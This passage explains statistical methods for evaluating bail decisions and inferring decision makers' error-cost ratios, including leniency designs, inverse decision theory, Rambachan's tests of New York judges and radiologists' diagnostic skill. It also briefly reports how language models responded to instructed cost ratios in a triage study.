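The most extreme assumption is that everyone the most lenient group jailed would have failed to appear. The model could then gain nothing by releasing those people, but it could still choose better among the others. The contraction figures allow a rough estimate of the remaining gain. Since judges jailed 26.4% of defendants overall, the most lenient group must have jailed about 16% and the other four groups about 29% on average. Choosing whom to jail by predicted risk would lower the rate in those four groups to about 22% with no more failures, reducing total detention by about 20%. If detention stayed the same, failures would fall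 by about 13%. So about half of each headline gain would remain, without any guess about the people the lenient judges jailed.

A logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, also outperformed the judges, though the machine learning model's gain was 25% larger. The team repeated the analysis on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, this time predicting either a failure to appear or a new arrest. Using the model could have reduced these outcomes by 18.8% at the same release rate, or reduced the number of people jailed by 24.5% without increasing these outcomes.

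### Better at any cost ratio

The argument that the model is better than the judges relies on dominance, so it works without first settling how bad each error is. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

In the contraction example, let u be the unknown number of the lenient judge's ten detainees who would have failed to appear. The 100 cases then include 18 + u people who would fail to appear. The strict judge released 14 of them and detained the other 4 + u, so the strict judge's remaining 16 − u detentions were needless. By the same calculation, the lenient judge and model together make 14 − u needless detentions.

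| Per 100 cases | Missed court dates | Needless detentions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 14 | 16 − u |
| Lenient judge, then model | 12 | 14 − u |

Whatever u is, the model has two fewer errors of each kind, so people should prefer it whether they think a needless detention is ten times as bad as a missed court date or a tenth as bad. More generally, if two systems jail the same number of comparable people and one has fewer missed court dates, it must also have fewer needless detentions, because more of the people it jailed would have failed to appear.

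Dominance can't settle every comparison. Moving from the lenient judge to the strict one prevents four missed court dates but adds six needless detentions, which is worthwhile only if a missed court date is at least 1.5 times as bad as a needless detention. Dominance also can't determine whether New York should take the 25% reduction in failures, the 42% reduction in detention or something in between. If the estimates are right, everybody should prefer any of these to what the judges did, but people who weigh the two errors differently will choose different ones.

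The argument also gives equal weight to every needless detention, so it doesn't rule out omitted payoff bias. The model's needless detentions, though fewer, could still do more harm if more of them fell on parents of small children.

### A copy that beats the original

Kleinberg and colleagues compared the predicted judge with the real ones using a rule that releases defendants in order of their predicted chance of release, highest first. At the same release rate, this rule led to fewer failures to appear than the judges' actual decisions, but the reduction was only about half as large as with the model trained on outcomes.

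Since the comparison is at equal release rates, the dominance argument applies again, and the copy is better than the original whichever error one thinks is worse. The copy is not trained on whether defendants failed to appear after release, so all its information about risk comes from the judges' own past decisions.

A real judge departs from the predicted decision because of something the model can't see, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's mood. The rule that ignored these unrecorded factors did better than the judges, and Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the factors were more noise than signal. Economists usually assume that a decision maker's extra information is useful, in which case the rule should have done worse.

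That seems right on average, but the noise could arise because one judge treats similar defendants differently from day to day, or because different judges consistently disagree about which defendants are risky. The predicted judge averages over both, much as Goldberg's average of 29 psychologists did. Some judges may still notice useful things, or most may do so occasionally, but the result means that they gained less this way than they lost.

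### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If defendants were randomly assigned to judges, a judge who released everyone would solve the problem of missing outcomes. The failure rate among that judge's defendants would match the rate for all defendants, including those whom other judges jail. No such judge exists, but Arnold and colleagues estimate what that failure rate would be.

The researchers use 595,186 New York cases heard by 268 judges, and count either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. For each judge, they plot the share of defendants released against the misconduct rate among those released. Misconduct tends to be higher among defendants released by more lenient judges, as one would expect if those judges release riskier people. The researchers fit a line through the points and read its value at a release rate of 100%.

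A simple model, adapted from one in their footnotes, shows why this works without monotonicity. Imagine that each judge lines up all defendants, from the first they would release to the last, and that risk rises steadily along the line. Let v be a defendant's position, from 0 to 1, and m the average risk of all defendants. Let s be the steepness of the rise, which is greater for a more skilled judge. The risk at position v is then m + s × (v − ½). A judge who releases a share r frees everyone from position 0 to position r. Their average position is r/2, so their misconduct rate is

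m − s × (1 − r) / 2

When r is 1, the second term is zero for any s. Judges can rank people differently and with different skill, but their results all approach m as they release more people.

But the method depends on fitting the right curve. In this table, m is 40%. In the middle column, all judges have the same skill (s = 0.4). In the right-hand column, stricter judges are more skilled, with s falling from 0.8 at a 70% release rate to 0.2 at 90%.

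| Share released | Misconduct rate, equal skill | Misconduct rate, strict judges more skilled |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 28% |
| 80% | 36% | 35% |
| 90% | 38% | 39% |
| 100%, from a straight line | 40% | 45% |
| 100%, true value | 40% | 40% |

A straight line overshoots by five points when strict judges are more skilled. A quadratic curve would give the right answer here, but researchers don't know in advance which curve they need.

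A five-point difference in the estimated rate of misconduct greatly changes the estimate of needless detentions. The judge in the right-hand column releases 80 of every 100 defendants, 28 of whom go on to misconduct. If the true rate for all defendants is 40%, then 12 of this judge's 20 detainees would have done the same, and 8 detentions were needless. If the rate is 45%, only 3 were. Courts cannot observe what detainees would have done if released, so the overall rate is used to fill in that row of the four-way table, and any error in the rate goes entirely into the estimate for detainees.

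For New York, a straight-line extrapolation gives misconduct rates of 33.8% for white defendants and 40.0% for black defendants. A fit that puts more weight on the most lenient judges gives 34.6% and 43.6%. Judges jailed about 30 of every 100 black defendants, so the 3.6-point difference between the two estimates for black defendants is equivalent to misconduct by roughly one in eight of those jailed. The extrapolation is more reliable where some judges release nearly everyone, because the line then extends only a short way beyond the data.

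Arnold and colleagues estimated these rates to measure discrimination. White defendants were 6.8 percentage points more likely to go free than black defendants arrested at the same time and place. Part of this gap could reflect different misconduct rates, so the researchers used their estimates to compare release rates for white and black defendants who would have behaved the same way. By their most conservative estimate, 4.2 of the 6.8 points remained. The gap tended to be larger for stricter judges.

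In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied the same method to a model's recommendations. They trained the model on released defendants without using race as an input, and set its threshold to match the judges' release rate. The model recommended release 10.4 percentage points more often for white defendants than for black defendants, and 7.9 points of this gap remained among people who would have behaved the same way. Most of the remaining gap came from false negatives. Among defendants who would have gone on to misconduct, their estimates imply that the model recommended release for about 65% of white defendants and 49% of black defendants.

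Missing outcomes mattered little for this measure, though Arnold and colleagues needed the extrapolation to learn that. When they calculated the measure for released defendants only, the gap was 1.2 points smaller, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

### Learning from several decision makers

Chen and colleagues use the same kind of data differently. They study the records of several decision makers to learn about people who look alike on file, then use what they learn to train a model.

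Suppose the two judges in the contraction example got their results with defendants who all look alike on file. The lenient judge released 90 of every 100, and 18 failed. The other 10 could add between 0 and 10 failures, so the true failure rate is between 18% and 28%. The strict judge's results give a range of 14% to 34%. Both judges saw the same kind of people, so the true rate must lie in both ranges. The strict judge's range contains all of the lenient judge's, so it doesn't narrow the estimate.

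Now suppose a third judge releases 85 of every 100, and only 11 fail. That gives a range of 11% to 26%, and the overlap of all three ranges shrinks to 18% to 26%. At least two of the ten people the lenient judge jailed would therefore have come to court, because otherwise the rate would be above 26%. Chen and colleagues prove that the range can't be narrowed further without more assumptions, because every value in the overlap fits the data.

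If monotonicity holds, however, the third judge's record is impossible. This judge would have jailed everyone the lenient judge jailed and five more people, and those five would have had to account for seven failures. In general, monotonicity places the most lenient judge's range inside every other judge's range. Adding judges therefore narrows the range only if they disagree about which people to release. Such disagreement would undermine some leniency designs, but it makes this one more informative.

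To get an exact rate, Chen and colleagues need another assumption. For two judges, their formula divides the difference in failures by the difference in releases. The lenient and strict judges give

(18 − 14) / (90 − 80) = 40%

This is the failure rate of the extra people whom the lenient judge released (a net figure if monotonicity fails). It equals the rate for everyone only if those extra people are typical. They would be typical if the lenient judge were ten percentage points more likely to release each person, with or without a warning sign. They would also be typical if the file contained everything relevant to the outcome, or if the hidden facts that influenced the judges were unrelated to the risk.

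In bail, the extra people are usually riskier than average, since strict judges try to jail the riskiest first. The assumption cannot hold in the example, because 40% is far outside the range of 18% to 28%. A straight-line extrapolation from the same two judges, in the style of Arnold and colleagues, gives 22.5%. Both calculations give an exact figure from the same records, and the figures differ only because of the assumptions made about the missing people. Chen and colleagues say that their assumption is often implausible.

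Their learning method can use either the exact rates or the ranges. With ranges, it looks for the model with the lowest worst-case error rate. When there are only two possible outcomes, this means predicting failure if the middle of the range is above 50%. The method also gives more weight to cases where a wrong prediction could reduce accuracy more.

They tested both versions on 10,459 approved home loan applications with known repayment outcomes. They invented ten loan officers, assigned the applications to them at random, and hid the outcomes of those the officers rejected. The officers' decisions depended partly on a variable withheld from the model. The more influence this variable had, the more the new methods improved on training with approved loans alone, and the version using ranges improved the most. It did better than the exact version even when the exact version's assumption was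 true, perhaps because dividing one noisy estimate by another gives unstable results. Real loan officers may not differ in the ways these methods need, and real lenders don't always assign applications at random.

Chen and colleagues call their method cost-sensitive, but its costs measure lost accuracy, not how bad anyone considers each error. Its 50% cutoff treats both errors as equally bad. In the example with three judges, the method would release the whole group, since the range of 18% to 26% is well below the cutoff. A judge with a 1:10 cost ratio, whose threshold is about 9%, would detain them all on the same evidence. That judge could reuse the ranges, which don't depend on the cost ratio, but would have to retrain the model.

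## Inferring the cost of errors from decisions

Few judges have stated a cost ratio, and surveys of the public mostly show which error people think is worse, not by how much. Decision makers' actual decisions are another source of evidence. A judge's cost share determines the level of risk at which they detain people, so someone who knows the risk in each case can infer the cost share from the judge's decisions, a method called inverse decision theory.

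A model that copies the judge's decisions can't replace knowledge of c. Laidlaw and Russell point out that an observer who knows c can predict what the judge would do with a different mix of cases, compare the judge's values with official guidelines, and apply those values with better risk estimates than the judge had. They also think that inferring c from decisions may work better than asking people for it, because people find it hard to compare errors in the abstract.

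### Working backwards from a screening rule

The method comes from medicine. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004), in *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening*, applied it to screening for precancerous lesions of the cervix. Under the standard of care, a woman first had a Pap smear, which tests cells from the cervix. If it was positive, she had a colposcopy, an examination under magnification, and if that was positive, a biopsy. Doctors treated her only if the biopsy was also positive. Treatment counts as the adverse action here, so a false positive means treating a healthy woman.

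The researchers estimated each test's accuracy from published studies and a sample of 624 women. They then assumed that the standard of care was the best available procedure, which meant every rival was at least as costly, counting both money and harm to patients. Each comparison with a rival limits what the costs can be. They found, for example, that skipping the biopsy and treating every woman with a positive colposcopy would be better if needless treatment cost less than 1.4 times as much as a biopsy. Anyone who thinks the standard of care is right must therefore think needless treatment costs at least that much.

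Together, the limits implied a cost-benefit ratio of at least 0.0862. In medicine, this ratio is usually the net cost of treating a healthy person divided by the net benefit of treating a sick one, which is the same as the cost ratio used here. Missing a lesion could therefore be at most 11.6 times as bad as treating a healthy woman, and c had to be at least 0.079. The method gives only a limit because many values would lead doctors to the same procedure.

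Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006), in *Inverse decision theory*, found evidence supporting the standard of care. But the same five researchers, in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007), concluded that the standard was probably not optimal and that it would be better to biopsy every woman with a positive Pap smear. This undermines the earlier limit of 0.0862 as a measure of anyone's values, because the calculation assumed that the standard was optimal. The limit still describes the values a person would need for the standard to make sense, and Davies and colleagues suggest checking whether such values are reasonable.

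### One inequality per decision

Laidlaw and Russell gave the first statistical analysis of the method. They study a yes-or-no decision that somebody makes many times. They start with the most favourable case, in which the decision maker always minimises expected cost and the observer knows the true probability that adverse action is warranted, given everything the decision maker saw.

Each decision then gives one inequality. If a judge releases a defendant, c must be above that defendant's risk, and if the judge detains the defendant, c must be at or below it. Together, these inequalities place c above the highest risk among released defendants and no higher than the lowest risk among detained defendants. Suppose a judge releases defendants with risks of 5%, 12%, 22% and 31%, and detains defendants with risks of 38%, 55% and 80%. Then c is above 0.31 and no higher than 0.38, which means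 a cost ratio between about 0.45:1 and 0.61:1.

Only the two decisions closest to the threshold mattered in this example. If the observer had seen only the defendants with risks of 5% and 80%, the ratio could have been anything from about 1:19 to 4:1. When every case is certain, the observer learns nothing. In one of Laidlaw and Russell's examples, a traveller has a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine this traveller, whether they cared more about public health or about freedom of movement. People with these different priorities might disagree about a traveller who had some symptoms and no test result.

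Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can infer c from clear-cut cases alone, however many there are, because every value of c leads to the same decisions in those cases. Uncertainty makes the inference possible, although researchers inferring preferences from behaviour had generally seen it as an extra difficulty.

### How many decisions it takes

Let ε be the largest error in c that the observer will accept, and δ the acceptable chance of a larger error. Let p_c be the density of cases near the threshold. A density of 1 means that 5% of all cases fall in a risk band of width 0.05 near the threshold.

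The observer needs at least one case with a risk between c and c + ε, and at least one with a risk between c − ε and c. The judge will have detained the first defendant, so the estimate can't be above c + ε, and will have released the second, so it can't be below c − ε. Each case has a chance of at least p_c × ε of falling in the upper band. The chance that all m cases miss it is therefore at most

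(1 − p_c × ε)^m ≤ e^(−m × p_c × ε)

The same is true of the lower band, so the chance of missing at least one of the bands is at most twice this. Setting that equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = log(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

where the logarithm is natural. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and p_c = 1, this is 3.69 / 0.05, or about 74 decisions.

Halving the acceptable error doubles the number of decisions needed, and so does halving the density. Greater confidence requires relatively few extra decisions, since reducing δ from 5% to 1% raises the number only from 74 to 106. The formula covers the case where an observer picks the worst value of c that fits the decisions. An observer who took the middle of the range would need only about 30 decisions if the risks were evenly spread around the threshold. But Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can do fundamentally better, because in the hardest problems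 the number must grow in proportion to 1 / (p_c × ε).

New York has more than enough decisions to find a busy judge's c to within 0.05, if the judge behaves as the theorem assumes. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of warnings to judges, lowering the warning level from 0.397 to 0.307 would jail another 3.8% of all defendants. These defendants fall in a band 0.09 wide, so the density there is at least 0.4. At that density, fewer than 200 decisions would be enough, and the 25 busiest judges heard an average of about 2,100 cases each in the test data alone.

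This precision is less useful the further the ratio is from 1:1. Near c = 0.5, an error of 0.05 changes the ratio from 1:1 to about 1.2:1. For someone with a 10:1 ratio, c is 0.909, and an error of 0.05 either way gives ratios from about 6:1 to 23:1. A more precise estimate would require many defendants with risks around 90%, but bail courts see very few of them.

The calculation also assumes that the judge uses the same c in every case. If c might depend on the charge, the observer can divide the cases by charge and repeat the analysis, but needs enough close cases in each group. Laidlaw and Russell suggest using the same approach to test for unfair treatment. For example, if an emergency doctor had a higher c for uninsured patients, the doctor would require a higher probability of a heart attack before treating them.

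### People who ignore some of the evidence

Real decision makers don't use all the evidence perfectly. Suppose a judge looks at whether defendants have missed court before but ignores their age, and the four groups below are equally large.

| Missed court before? | Age | True risk | Average risk for that record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Under 25 | 50% | 35% | Release |
| No | 25 or over | 20% | 35% | Release |
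| Yes | Under 25 | 60% | 45% | Detain |
| Yes | 25 or over | 30% | 45% | Detain |

An observer who uses the true risks reaches a contradiction, because releasing the first group implies that c is above 0.5, while detaining the last group implies that it is at most 0.3. An observer who knows that the judge ignores age should instead use the average risk for each record, which puts c between 0.35 and 0.45. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the formula for the number of decisions still holds here, as long as the observer measures risk and density using only the evidence that the judge uses.

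If the observer doesn't know what the judge ignores, they have to look for a combination of evidence and c that reproduces every decision. In the table, no value of c would lead to these decisions if the judge used age alone or both facts, so the judge must be using the record alone. But if the true risks of the two detained groups were 80% and 55%, a judge who used both facts and had a c between 0.50 and 0.55 would make the same four decisions as a judge who ignored age and had a c between 0.35 and 0.675. The observer would need more varied cases to distinguish these two judges.

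Precise estimates now require many more decisions. The number needed grows with 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many, and it also grows with the variety of rules that the judge might be using. Laidlaw and Russell construct a hard problem with two possible rules. With a density of 0.1, an acceptable error of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, their proof implies that 5,700 decisions are not enough. If the observer knew which evidence the judge used, 3,700 would be enough. If the judge relies on only a few of the recorded facts, the number of decisions needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of facts recorded.

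The guarantee for unknown evidence also needs a technical condition. Roughly, if a wrong account of the evidence nearly reproduces the judge's decisions, it must also nearly reproduce the decisions the judge would have made with a slightly different c. Laidlaw and Russell give an example in which this condition fails and c can't be recovered.

All these results still assume that the judge makes the best possible use of the evidence they consider. A more natural assumption is that the judge's decisions are at least close to the best possible, but then even unlimited data may not identify c. Suppose defendants' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a judge detains at 0.45 or above. This rule is optimal for a judge whose c is 0.45 and nearly optimal for one whose c is 0.55. The second judge would lose only as much as they would from about nine extra needless detentions in 1,000 cases. An observer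 who allows for losses of that size can't tell which c the judge has. Armstrong and Mindermann have proved a much more general result of this kind.

### A check on language models

Researchers rarely know a person's true cost ratio, so they have little to check these inferences against. The inferences are easier to check for language models, because researchers can tell a model which ratio to use. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,248 written descriptions of patients. They asked each model, in separate queries, for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. They then found the threshold that best fit each model's recommendations, given the probabilities it gave.

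The instructions ranged from treating a missed emergency as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary referral to treating it as one hundredth as bad. For GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering, the recovered ratios were close to the instructed ones across most of this range. The ratios for Claude models shifted in the right direction but not as far. When GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models answered with little or no reasoning, their ratios barely changed. Without an instruction, all the models treated missed emergencies as worse than unnecessary referrals, but by amounts that varied between models and between reasoning settings of the same model.

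A mismatch with the instruction could mean that the model didn't use the ratio, or that it didn't act on its stated probability. The second explanation is plausible for small models. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six of them on simple decisions and found that they changed their stated probabilities when given the payoffs, and sometimes chose actions that didn't follow from those probabilities. Bail judges usually don't state a probability, so an observer has to get one from another source.

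### The thresholds of New York's judges

No single value of c fits the judges' decisions when risk is measured by the probabilities from Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The judges jailed some defendants with very low predicted risk and released nearly half of the riskiest 1%. Differences in leniency among judges can't explain this, since even the strictest fifth released about 60% of defendants.

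Kleinberg and colleagues therefore looked at marginal defendants, the extra people whom stricter groups of judges jail. For each of the four stricter groups, they estimated the threshold as the 25th percentile of these defendants' predicted risk, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary. The lowest predicted risk would mark the threshold if judges made no mistakes, but with real judges it would mostly reflect mistakes. Treating each group's 25th percentile as a value of c gives the following cost ratios.

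| Group of judges | Share detained | Implied threshold | Cost ratio | Needless detentions as bad as one missed court date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient | 23.7% | 0.397 | 0.66:1 | 1.5 |
| Middle | 26.7% | 0.351 | 0.54:1 | 1.8 |
| Second strictest | 30.6% | 0.338 | 0.51:1 | 2.0 |
| Strictest | 39.4% | 0.307 | 0.44:1 | 2.3 |

On these figures, every group treats a missed court date as worse than a needless detention. Blackstone's 10:1 ratio puts the greater weight on the other error and is 15 to 23 times as high as the groups' ratios. A judge could consistently accept both Blackstone's ratio and one of these, since Blackstone was writing about punishment, not bail. But a small change in the thresholds would not close the gap. Even a 2:1 ratio would mean detaining only at a risk of 67% or more, which is above the model's average prediction for the riskiest 1%.

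Kleinberg and colleagues think the figures are probably lower bounds on the thresholds the judges had in mind. But the figures don't fit the usual meaning of a 25th percentile, which would put three quarters of the marginal defendants above the threshold. A warning at 0.397 would stop the release of 2.9% of all defendants. Since judges released about half of even the riskiest defendants, no more than about 6% of all defendants can have been above 0.397. Only a third of the second group's extra detainees came from the riskiest 12%, so at most a third of them can have been above 0.397.

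The figures make more sense if the percentile counts down from the riskiest person, as it does elsewhere in the study, where the "1st percentile" means the riskiest 1%. Most of the marginal defendants would then have a predicted risk below the implied threshold, so the judges' real thresholds could be lower than the table suggests, and their ratios even further from 10:1.

The probabilities also come from the model, not the judges. If a judge estimated a defendant's risk at 60% when the model's estimate was 35%, a decision to detain would be compatible with a ratio as high as 1.5:1. The differences between the groups are similarly ambiguous, because the strictest judges may care more about missed court dates or may expect more of them to occur.

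Finally, the thresholds refer only to failure to appear. A judge might also want to prevent new crimes, despite New York's law, and detain anyone with at least a 50% chance of either missing court or being rearrested. This judge's ratio is 1:1. But if a typical defendant at that threshold had a 35% risk of missing court, an observer who looked only at court attendance would infer a ratio of 0.54:1. The observer would mistake the judge's concern about crime for a greater concern about missed court dates.

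### When the true risks are unknown

Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that the observer rarely knows the true probabilities, and they leave estimating them to existing statistical methods. That is reasonable for cervical screening, where researchers can do a biopsy whatever the other tests show. Davies and colleagues had a biopsy result for every woman in their data. A court has no equivalent test for the people it jails, so the New York model's predictions may be too low for some of them.

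The error in c can be large. In the earlier example of 100 young defendants with identical files, the judge released 80 people with a 10% risk and detained 20 with a warning sign that put their risk at 80%. These decisions fit any c above 0.1 and up to 0.8. An observer with only the court's records would estimate a 10% risk for all 100. The releases would then imply that c is above 0.1, and the detentions that it is no higher than 0.1.

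The observer would probably conclude that c is about 0.1, which means that the judge considers a missed court date nine times as bad as a needless detention. But the judge could consider a needless detention up to four times as bad as a missed court date. An observer who was willing to assume a limit on how much riskier the detained defendants are could at least calculate a range for c.

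## Telling error costs apart from skill and mistaken belief

Suppose a judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, while colleagues with comparable cases release 75. The judge may consider missed court dates worse than the colleagues do. The judge may be less able to tell risky defendants from safe ones, and so jail more people as a precaution. Or the judge may overestimate how often defendants miss court. Only the first explanation concerns the cost share c, so an observer who wants to learn c from these decisions has to account for the other two.

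A mistaken belief can lead to the same decisions as a difference in values. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a risk of one third means odds of 1 to 2. A judge who has a 1:1 cost ratio but overestimates everybody's odds of failing to appear by a factor of two would think a true risk of one third was 50%, and so would detain anyone whose true risk is at least one third. A judge with accurate beliefs and a 1:2 ratio, whose c is 1/3, would do the same. Because the two judges agree in every case, we couldn't distinguish them however many decisions we observed. In general, doubling the odds has the same effect as halving the cost ratio.

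Researchers can more easily tell mistaken beliefs apart from error costs when a judge's estimates are too high for some defendants and too low for others, because those mistakes can produce decisions that no single value of the error cost c explains.

### Bounds on the cost share

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out which values of c fit a judge's record when the judge may know things that aren't in the file. Rambachan starts by assuming that the judge's risk estimates are accurate. A judge who minimises expected cost releases people only if their risk is no higher than c, so the average risk in any released group can't be higher than c either. If 30% of a released group fail to appear, c must be at least 0.30, whatever private information the judge used. By the same reasoning, the failure rate that detained defendants would have had if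 released can't be below c.

This is true of every type of defendant, where a type means everyone with the same recorded characteristics. If the judge applies the same c to several types, then

highest failure rate among released defendants of any type ≤ c ≤ lowest ceiling on the failure rate among detained defendants of any type

The right-hand side uses the highest rate that fits the other evidence, because the court never sees what detained defendants would have done if released.

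| Type of defendant | Failure rate of those released | Ceiling on failure rate of those detained |
|---|---|---|
| Never missed court before | 12% | 45% |
| Missed court before | 30% | 60% |

Here c is between 0.30 and 0.45, so the judge thinks a missed court date is between 1.2 and 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention. Rambachan proves that nobody can narrow such a range without further assumptions, because for every c inside it, some private information would have led the judge to these decisions.

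The ceilings can come from more lenient colleagues. Suppose the judge sees 120 defendants who have never missed court, detains 20 and releases 100, of whom 12 miss court. A colleague who sees 120 such defendants from the same pool detains only 8 and releases 112, of whom 13 miss court. Even if all 8 detainees would have missed court too, at most 21 of every 120 such defendants would do so if released. Since 12 of the first judge's released defendants missed court, at most 9 of that judge's 20 detainees, or 45%, would have. The calculation assumes random assignment but not monotonicity.

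Suppose a third judge detains only 4 of 120 defendants and also has 13 failures. At most 17 of every 120 would then miss court, which leaves at most 5 among the first judge's 20 detainees and lowers the ceiling to 25%. Since c can't be both at least 0.30 and at most 0.25, the first judge is misjudging risk if the other assumptions hold.

This judge could do better at any cost ratio. Jailing 20 of the released defendants who had missed court before would prevent 6 missed court dates on average. Releasing the 20 detainees who had never missed court would add at most 5. The same number of people would be in jail, with at least one fewer missed court date and at least one fewer needless detention.

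### Why the test needs two assumptions

The example relied on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some case characteristics affect a judge's estimate of risk but not the costs the judge assigns to errors. A past missed court date could raise the judge's estimate of the risk of another, but it couldn't change how bad the judge considered a needless detention.

Without that assumption, there is no contradiction. The judge's c could be between 0.12 and 0.25 for people who have never missed court and between 0.30 and 0.60 for people who have. Such a judge would be less bothered by needlessly jailing someone who had never missed court than someone who had. That preference would be strange, but it is consistent with the decisions.

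The contradiction also disappears if the ceilings are 100%. For example, the judge might detain only people who have told a friend in the courtroom that they plan to run, all of whom would have run. Any c from 0.30 up to 1 then fits. Even the lower limit of 0.30 assumes the judge's estimates are accurate, since a judge who released risky people by mistake would appear to have chosen a high c deliberately. Rambachan proves that detecting such mistakes requires both an exclusion restriction and informative ceilings.

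The restriction doesn't have to cover every characteristic of a defendant. A researcher who suspects that judges are more lenient towards the young can let c depend on age and look for contradictions only among defendants of similar age. Rambachan suggests deciding what c may depend on by following earlier research, by following what the law or social norms allow judges to consider, or by trying several possibilities to see whether the answer changes.

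Facts missing from the file are harder to handle. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) assume that such facts can affect the judge's estimate of risk but not the judge's error costs. They acknowledge that family circumstances could break this assumption. Suppose a judge accepts a higher risk of missed court dates from single parents than from other defendants, for the sake of their children, and single parents also miss court more often. The defendants this judge releases would then miss court at a high rate, and the judge could fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk.

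### Five judges in New York

Rambachan separately tested the 25 judges who heard the most cases in the New York bail data, each with at least 5,000. Kleinberg and colleagues had already concluded that the city's judges misjudge risk, but they pooled the judges. In Rambachan's view, pooling requires assuming that all the judges have the same error costs and the same private information, an assumption that separate tests avoid.

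Even 5,000 cases are too few to compare every type of defendant. Coding the recorded facts as yes-or-no answers produced 134,062 types, with about four cases each in the whole sample. Rambachan instead sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, using a model trained on defendants other judges had released, and took the ceilings from the most lenient fifth of judges. A judge failed the test if released defendants from the five riskier bands missed court at a rate above the ceiling for detained defendants from the five safer bands, by more than chance would explain.

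| What may affect the judge's costs | Judges who fail | Judges who fail after correction |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded characteristics | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The correction is needed because one or two judges could fail by chance in 25 tests at the usual 5% standard. The stricter standard keeps the chance of wrongly failing even one judge to 5%.

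The abstract of the published version, Rambachan (2024), gives the result as at least 20% of judges. This figure comes from five of the 25 busiest judges, and it applies to the other 240 in the sample only if they are similar. It is also a minimum, since a judge can make mistakes that the test is too weak to detect.

Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes both 20% and 32% from the published paper. The 32% probably comes from a separate test of judges' choices between releasing people outright and setting bail conditions, which also involve predicting who can pay. Rambachan and Ludwig report that between 32% and 52% of judges fail that test, depending on what the test allows to affect judges' error costs. The 20% is also a share of judges, but the article presents it as how much more accurate algorithms would be than judges.

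The judges who failed mostly underreacted to differences in risk. Suppose the true risk is 20% in the safest band and 80% in the riskiest. The odds are 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, a sixteenfold difference. A judge who put these risks at 33% and 67% would see only a fourfold difference, and so would a judge who put them at 43% and 75%. The method can therefore detect underreaction without showing whether a judge's estimates are too high or too low overall. It can't determine c for these judges, because a general tendency to overestimate risk looks the same as a low c.

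For every judge who failed when c could depend on race together with age or charge, the largest contradiction involved the two safest or the two riskiest bands. Most of these contradictions concerned black defendants. When Rambachan and Ludwig looked only at the middle of the risk range, every judge passed.

A judge's values could produce the same pattern. People who repeatedly miss court are often there on petty charges, and a judge might think jail is out of proportion for them. Someone facing a very serious charge for the first time might be likely to come to court, but frightening to release. A judge who thinks this way would free many high-risk defendants and jail some low-risk ones on purpose. Letting c differ between felonies and lesser charges answers only part of this objection, because a felony can be anything from theft to murder. More judges failed that version of the test, but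 it also used different risk bands, which may be why a more forgiving assumption didn't lower the number.

Judges may also care about new crimes, despite New York's law. Rambachan and Ludwig repeated the test, counting either a missed court date or a new arrest as the outcome, and between 64% and 92% of judges failed. In another version, they treated missed court dates, non-violent arrests and violent arrests as three separate outcomes, and the results were the same as in the table. But that version adds up the three risks with equal weight, so a judge who cares much more about violence than about missed court dates could fail it without making a mistake.

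### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Differences in skill are a separate problem, since a judge or doctor can have accurate beliefs on average and still be bad at telling cases apart. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied this in the emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which treats US military veterans. They kept about 4.7 million of 5.5 million chest X-rays, read by 3,199 radiologists. Each X-ray usually went to whoever was on call, so assignment was close to random at a given place and time.

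The adverse action here is diagnosing pneumonia and giving antibiotics, so a false positive means treating a patient who doesn't have pneumonia, and a false negative, or miss, means sending home a patient who does. Doctors often can't tell whether a patient on antibiotics ever had pneumonia, so outcomes are known only for untreated patients. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when an untreated patient was diagnosed with pneumonia within the next ten days.

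Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, but they would have missed fewer if all radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in caution. The pattern was even stronger in the 44 locations where the assignment of patients looked most random.

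An invented example shows how this can happen when two radiologists have the same values. Each sees 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have pneumonia.

| Per 1,000 patients | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 60 | 120 |
| Diagnosed and have pneumonia | 45 | 36 |
| Sent home | 940 | 880 |
| Sent home with pneumonia | 5 | 14 |

Suppose the risk of pneumonia is 75% among the patients A treats, 30% among those B treats, and below 2% among those either radiologist sends home. Suppose also that neither can sort patients more finely. If both have a c of 0.13, both are making the best decisions they can. B treats more people because B is less able to tell from an X-ray who has pneumonia, which leaves more patients under suspicion. An observer who looked only at diagnosis rates would wrongly conclude that B was more worried about misses.

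Radiologists like these violate monotonicity, which would require B to treat everyone A would treat, plus 60 others. B would then miss at most 5 cases. B misses 14, so at least 9 of the patients B sends home have pneumonia that A would have treated. Many leniency designs estimate the effect of a decision by dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in decisions. Here that gives (14 − 5) / (120 − 60) = 0.15, as if every 100 extra diagnoses caused 15 extra cases of untreated pneumonia. Chan and colleagues' estimate from the real data had the same absurd sign.

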